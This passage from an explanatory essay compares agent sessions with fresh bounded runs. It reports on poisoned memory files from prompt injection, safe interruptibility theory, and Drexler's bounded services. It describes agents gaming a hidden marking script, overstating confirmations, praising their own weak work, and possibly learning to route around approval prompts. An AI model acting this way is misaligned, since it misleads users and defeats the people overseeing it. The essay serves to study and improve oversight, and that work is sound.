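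GPT-5.2 never installed the bad package, but not because it detected the danger. In one trial it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package. An agent's memory can therefore be getting worse even when its rate of harm is low.

### Finding the cause afterwards

A person who watches only the later session sees an ordinary request, sensible steps and a finished summary. The hostile text may be gone by then, or it may have arrived in a colleague's session, since teams often share project instruction files. She could catch the wrong company by comparing the summary with the original record, but nothing would prompt her to. If she corrected only the summary, the stored rule could put the same company into the next summary.

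Automatic filters still miss most of these attacks. Xie and colleagues tested four prompt injection filters, and none detected more than 15% of the attacks in the first session or more than 36% in the second.

Inspecting the memory directly works better, at least where the notes are readable. In Claude Code, one command opens the stored notes and another lists the memory files loaded into the current session. Many notes also show when they were last changed. However, Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period and keeps the notes, so a user may find a strange rule after the transcript that explains it has been deleted. ChatGPT offers a summary of what it remembers and sometimes lists sources under a reply, but OpenAI says both can be incomplete.

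Source labels could help the software as well as the user. Li and colleagues grouped all the copies that came from one source and put only one in the prompt, or none if a verified correction had replaced it. Accuracy rose from 83% to 92% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78% to 92% with Kimi K2.6. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the same method cut DeepSeek's accuracy from 38% to 21%, because it withheld old information without a good replacement.

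The benchmark also supplied accurate labels, which a real system would have to produce itself. The agent is a poor choice for labeling because Hermes and OpenJarvis often recorded unanswered proposals as confirmed. The surrounding software should record the source of each piece of text when it arrives.

In ChatGPT, deleting a chat can leave behind a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. A user who wants the information gone has to delete both, along with any copies in files and connected apps.

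Deleting a note also doesn't undo work the agent has already done because of it. In the repeated test with the private key, Haiku 4.5 followed the rule in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the first session had left the harmful code in a project file, and the agent then treated that code as an example. Removing the rule after that session would have left the code in place.

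They recommend that a person explicitly review any change to important memory files. This is probably a better use of her attention than approving individual actions, because such changes should be much rarer and she can stop a bad rule before it does any damage. Users may still find these reviews annoying. The fictional user in the experiment had told the agent never to ask before updating its notes.

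### Could an agent learn to avoid being stopped?

An agent that remembers being stopped by a person might learn to respect her wishes, or it might learn to avoid being stopped. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's theoretical paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) examines the second possibility in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards.

In one example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot then gets less reward for going outside, so it may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to teach it that.

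Whether it does depends on how it learns. Two standard methods update the estimated value of an action towards these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action it actually takes)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ sets how much later rewards count. In an invented example, r = 0 and γ = 1. Once the robot is outside, fetching a box is worth 10 and going back in empty-handed is worth 2. Sorting indoors is worth 8. If a person forces the robot back in on half its trips, Sarsa values going out at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the robot stays in. Q-learning still values going out at 10, because it counts the best available action even when the person prevents it.

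Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, including that the agent keeps exploring and that interruptions leave it enough opportunity to learn. Standard Sarsa lacks the property, but a small change provides it. They also constructed a safely interruptible version of an idealized learner for a much wider range of environments.

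These proofs don't transfer directly to a language model that reads notes. The model does not update a table of action values between sessions, so its designers can't choose a learning rule that ignores the interruptions. If a note mentions that the woman stopped the agent, the event is part of the next prompt. The guarantee also concerns behaviour after unlimited learning, whereas one note can change what an agent does the next morning. The theory may still be relevant to the model's training, which often includes reinforcement learning.

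The goal is different too. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns, but the woman wants the agent to learn from hers so that she won't have to stop it again in November. The agent should learn that she wants to see the sheet before it goes out, but not that a different mail program would have avoided the approval prompt.

Note-taking software could mix up these two lessons even if the agent doesn't intend it. One component of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system looks for tool calls that failed and then succeeded when retried, and turns the pattern into a rule for next time. It reads only the tool calls, not the conversation, which keeps its rules focused. If a blocked email looks like a failed call in that record, and the agent then sends the email through the command line, the component might store the workaround as good practice. This is a guess,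 and Vahdat and Vaezipoor did not test it.

A brief search found no direct test from 2025 or 2026, but it may have missed one. Zou and colleagues ran a related test, but they changed the user's request partway through a task and did not look at how agents behave in later tasks. Researchers could test this directly by giving two copies of an agent the same memory, except that one copy's notes record that a person had stopped it. They could then offer both copies a route with an approval prompt and a route without one, and count how often each copy chooses the route without the prompt.

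## When is it better to start afresh?

The obvious alternative to a session is a bounded run, in which a stateless agent gets one full instruction and a limited set of tools. Because the agent keeps no notes, it can't carry a bad one into later work. Much of the case for this design concerns human control, which Zhang and colleagues also want from sessions.

A bounded run is easier to test than a session. A developer who wants to know how often the expense agent goes wrong can save one instruction and a copy of a mailbox, run the agent on them 50 times and count the failures. The runs will differ because the model's output varies, but they all start from the same input. In a session, the sixth round starts from everything the user and the agent wrote in the first five. If a user might say any of ten things in each round, there are 100,000 possible sequences of user messages before round six,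 and a developer can test only a tiny share of them.

Starting afresh also makes the instructions easier to review, because they are all in one text. A colleague can approve that text before the agent acts, and an auditor can later compare it with the result. In a session, the instructions are spread over several messages, some of which cancel others, and a summary may have left some instructions out.

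Errors from one run also can't mislead the next through its context, as earlier mistakes did in the experiments by Laban and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues. But errors can still pile up within a long run, so this is an argument for short runs as well as separate ones.

### Drexler's bounded tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made a more general case for bounded tasks before people were using language models as agents. He proposes that people use AI systems far more capable than humans as a large collection of services, each performing tasks of limited scope and duration, rather than build a single agent with lasting goals of its own. He thinks essentially all practical tasks have such limits or could have them.

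The argument responds to a worry raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that agents with very different goals could all benefit from the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and staying switched on until next year would not help it translate that sentence. Long-term plans waste resources when a task ends soon, so developers who optimize for speed and cost will tend to remove them.

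Drexler also thinks developers can control memory from outside, without understanding what happens inside the model. In a digital system, they can separate doing a task from learning from it, and they can restore the system to a saved state to limit what it retains. A component also can't pass on information it never received.

Starting afresh can help when one AI system checks another. Drexler argues that AI systems will find it harder to collude against the people supervising them if each one makes "history-blind, single-move decisions", because shared history and repeated dealings make collusion easier. A fresh reviewer can also help with the more ordinary problem of leniency. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported that its agents tended to praise their own work even when it was obviously mediocre, and that a separate evaluating agent was much easier to make sceptical. Separation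 alone was not enough, since early versions of the evaluator found real problems and then approved the work anyway.

Drexler's argument depends on more than an empty context. He describes ordinary tasks as having bounds on their purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects, but clearing the context sets none of these. The one-shot expense agent had a narrow task and no memory, and it still mailed the flights and the hotel to the manager. Limits on what an agent may do have to come from its permissions and budget. Drexler also warns that following his model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors".

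### What a fresh start costs

In a bounded run, the user can't notice that the agent has misunderstood her until she sees the result. She can check sooner by splitting the job into several runs, but each run then needs the decisions from earlier runs as input.

A new agent also needs to know the reasons for earlier decisions. Suppose the woman had the earlier agent leave one hotel bill out of the sheet because her company pays that hotel directly. The sheet doesn't record that reason, so a new agent that finds the receipt with no matching row would reasonably assume that someone forgot the bill, and add the row.

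A restart doesn't undo anything outside the context either, and it can make things worse. If the first run mailed the sheet and the second has no record of it, the manager may get it twice. The new agent may also copy bad work left in the project files, as Haiku 4.5 did with the code that exposed a private key.

All these problems come partly from missing information, and a short document could supply much of it. For the expense job, it might list the eleven receipts, the decision to leave out the hotel and the reason for it, the rule about showing her the sheet first, and the workbook's location. It might also note that nobody has sent anything yet. She reads, corrects and approves the document, and the next run starts with a clean context and this record.

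Using the record would take little extra computation. In the earlier token example, reading a 1,500-token record at each of the ten steps would raise the fresh agent's total from 110,000 tokens to 125,000, which is still about a ninth of the session's 1.11 million. The new agent may also need some extra steps to inspect the workbook, and the woman needs a few minutes to read the record.

### Summarizing in place or resetting

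Anthropic's engineers came to a similar design because they wanted agents to write software for hours without help. VentureBeat quotes their November 2025 post on the problem that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". One agent set up the project and split the specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session to read.

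The March 2026 post contrasts compaction, after which the same agent carries on, with a context reset, in which the software clears the whole context and starts a new agent. The new agent gets a handover file that describes the state of the work and the next steps, and it depends on that file being good enough to work from.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because it tended to wrap up work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" and found that compaction alone did not fix it. Resets did, but they made the system slower and more complex and used extra tokens.

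Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, and the engineers went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineers also stopped dividing the work into separate features. In one test, the agent that built a music program worked coherently for more than two hours, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. A separate evaluator still found serious gaps, including a record button that didn't record anything.

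In these posts, engineers describe their own products, without a controlled comparison of resets and compaction. They wanted to build applications without human intervention, so their experience is about keeping an agent on task. It doesn't show whether a person can step in more easily during one long session or a series of fresh ones. It does suggest that a fixed rule about when to reset will go out of date as models change.

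Training can also improve compaction. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write summaries that would lead it to act much as it would have with the full history. This raised its scores by 4.6 points on web research and 4.3 points on software repair, compared with training that rewarded only completed tasks. Such a summary could also preserve bad habits from the full history, although the training still rewarded success at the task. A developer who wants an agent to stop repeating a mistake may therefore have more reason to reset it than to summarize its history well.

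Anthropic's newer service keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window. The software can retrieve original events from the log that compaction dropped. If the program running the agent crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event, which makes a restart much less risky. However, the log also includes mistakes and any hostile text, and nobody has approved it as a basis for further work.

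### A record that changes only after a check

AstronOS, a system from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, distinguishes between what an agent has produced and what later agents may rely on. Nie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AstronOS*, describe a record of accepted facts, decisions and files with a version number. Slightly simplified, each step works like this:

input = Prepare(record version v, new material)

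candidate = Execute(input)

change = Check(candidate, current record)

version v + 1 = Commit(change), if the check passes and v is still the current version

If the check fails, the record stays as it was. If someone has changed the record in the meantime, the software must reject the result or recalculate it from the new version and repeat the check. Suppose the agent is adding up eleven receipts from version 3 when the woman enters a taxi fare, which creates version 4. The agent's total is now out of date and can't enter the record. This is a sensible way to deal with stale evidence, a problem that every agent in Huang and colleagues' tests failed to handle.

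An accepted result can still be wrong. If the software checks only that each row has a date and an amount, the duplicate hotel bill passes and becomes part of the official record. Rejecting a result also doesn't undo what a tool has already done elsewhere, like sending an email. Nie and colleagues leave these effects to separate measures, such as tools that are safe to run twice.

They tested the system on ten invented planning tasks. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to decide which changes to include in a software update, which to postpone and in what order to make them. In five tasks, it received all the material at once. In the other five, it received the material in three stages, each in a fresh session, so it had to carry forward its earlier plan and adjust it to new test results. A program marked the answers, and a run failed if any essential part was wrong.

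Nie and colleagues compared five ways of handing over earlier work and ran each task three times with each:

| What a later stage received | One-stage tasks passed (of 15) | Three-stage tasks passed (of 15) | Tokens per attempt | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the original material | 15 | 0 | 59,268 | 42.3 |
| The full history | 14 | 2 | 67,726 | 57.2 |
| The AstronOS record | 14 | 14 | 65,616 | 73.8 |
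| A text summary of the last decision | 15 | 0 | 60,763 | 33.2 |
| The last decision as structured data | 14 | 0 | 60,083 | 32.1 |

AstronOS was the slowest method, but it used the fewest tokens per pass. Counting failed attempts, it used 70,303, while the others used between 118,537 and 128,749. On one-stage tasks, where there was nothing to hand over, it passed no more tasks than the others.

The result of 14 against 0 is not strong evidence for a checked record, because the methods differed in too many ways. AstronOS ran on its own software and the other four on a simpler program. Despite its clean start, AstronOS gave the model about 100,000 characters of prompt text on the three-stage tasks, compared with 35,000 for the full history and 17,000 for the summaries. It also called the model an extra time between stages.

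The zeros are suspicious too. In the failed runs that Nie and colleagues describe, including one with each kind of summary, the model completed the first stage correctly but saved no decisions in the later ones and never submitted a final answer. That looks more like a problem with the simpler program's instructions than with the summaries' content. The summary runs also took place later than the others, so changes to the model service could have affected them.

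Nie and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose giving the simpler program the same text that AstronOS supplies. Their experiment also didn't test the protection against outdated results. No competing changes occurred, and the researchers could not establish that the software tied these tasks to a particular version of the record. The experiment shows that one complete system worked well on one kind of staged task, but it doesn't show how much of that came from checking the record.

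### Lessons from earlier runs

*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, describes a system that also moved from fresh contexts to continuous sessions. Forage collects information, such as the specifications of every desktop graphics card NVIDIA has released, when nobody knows in advance how much there is. A planning agent collects the data, and an evaluating agent estimates the total and decides when to stop. The first version rebuilt each agent's context from logs in every round, but in the second, each agent keeps its own session for the whole run.

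Xie wanted the evaluator to see how its estimates had changed. If it counted 255 products in the first round and 273 in the third, it can consider whether it has found nearly everything or is still finding more. If a session fails, the software first tries to save any usable work the agent has written to disk. If that fails, it starts a replacement agent with a summary of the run so far.

A run can last at most eight rounds because the sessions keep growing and Xie expects performance to decline as the context fills up. But the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much context a run has used. On a hard mathematics problem, six of 18 runs failed because the planner used up its context on reasoning before it had written any code. The eight-round limit did not help because none of the six completed a productive round. Xie explains the change but did not compare continuous sessions with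 rebuilt contexts, so the report doesn't show that the change improved the results.

Each new run does start afresh, with access to lessons that agents wrote after earlier runs. On the graphics-card task, Xie gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lessons from six runs by the stronger Claude Opus 4.6:

| Average of six runs | Coverage | Rounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet without lessons | 93.1% | 7.0 | $9.40 |
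| Sonnet with Opus's lessons | 98.6% | 4.5 | $5.13 |
| Opus | 99.7% | 4.0 | $5.05 |

The saving is believable, because Sonnet had lessons on which websites block automated access and which tables are hard to read. The coverage figures are harder to interpret, because each run measured coverage against its own estimate of the total number of products, and a run could reach a higher percentage just by making a lower estimate. The estimates were between 266 and 359 with the lessons and between 320 and 411 without them.

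Three of the runs with lessons gave exactly 266, which Xie treats as the strongest evidence that the lessons improved the agents' judgment. But one of these evaluators justified its figure by saying it matched earlier runs in the stored lessons. Agreement among agents that read the same notes is weak evidence that the notes are right.

During development, one bad lesson also spread. The planner found the evaluator's hidden marking script, ran it and tailored its answer to the script's checks. The software saved this as a useful lesson, and later runs inherited it. Xie found the problem by reading the logs, excluded the affected runs and put the two agents' files in separate workspaces. Forage never overwrites a lesson, so a correction is stored alongside the mistake, and no person has to approve either one. A person approving each lesson would have had a chance to ask how the planner knew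 what the script checked.

That person might also have missed it. Neither Nie and colleagues nor Xie had people review the record between runs, and many people in the earlier studies overlooked errors in finished work. A one-page record should be easier to check than a long log, but this still needs testing.

### Choosing a design

Different parts of a job can call for different designs. The woman with the expense report is still deciding what to include, so she could collect the receipts and correct the sheet in a session. She can't take back the email once it's sent, so she could approve the finished sheet and then start a new run whose only task is to mail that file to one address.

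Whether to restart also depends on how well the session is going. In Li and colleagues' test, blanking a model's earlier replies fixed many failed conversations but spoiled some successful ones. A person therefore has a better reason to restart after repeated mistakes than after a fixed number of rounds.

In the table, "experiments" means that tests support the choice itself, and "mixed" means that tests show the problem but support for the remedy comes at least partly from reasoning.

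| Feature of the task | Suggested design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is clear and the user knows all the details | One-shot run | Experiments: models usually did better with the whole request at once |
| The user corrects details as she sees results | Session | Mixed: corrections rescued many tasks, but no test compared this with a restart from a reviewed record |
| The user switches to a different task | Restart from a reviewed record | Mixed: task switches lowered scores, and removing old dialogue helped after other changes |
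| The agent can easily reverse its actions | Session | Reasoning: a late correction costs little |
| One action is irreversible | Separate one-shot run for that action, after an enforced approval | Reasoning |
| The run is short, with all the material available | One-shot run | Experiments: all five methods passed 14 or 15 of 15 one-stage tasks in the test by Nie and colleagues |
| The run is long and has several stages | Session if the model copes well with compaction, otherwise a restart from a reviewed record | Mixed: engineers' experience and one experiment that changed many things at once |
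| The inputs come from trusted sources | Session, if the user expects to make changes | Reasoning |
| The inputs may contain hostile text | One-shot run without long-term memory, with a person reviewing anything that a later run will read | Mixed: experiments showed that saved instructions affect later sessions, but did not test this review |
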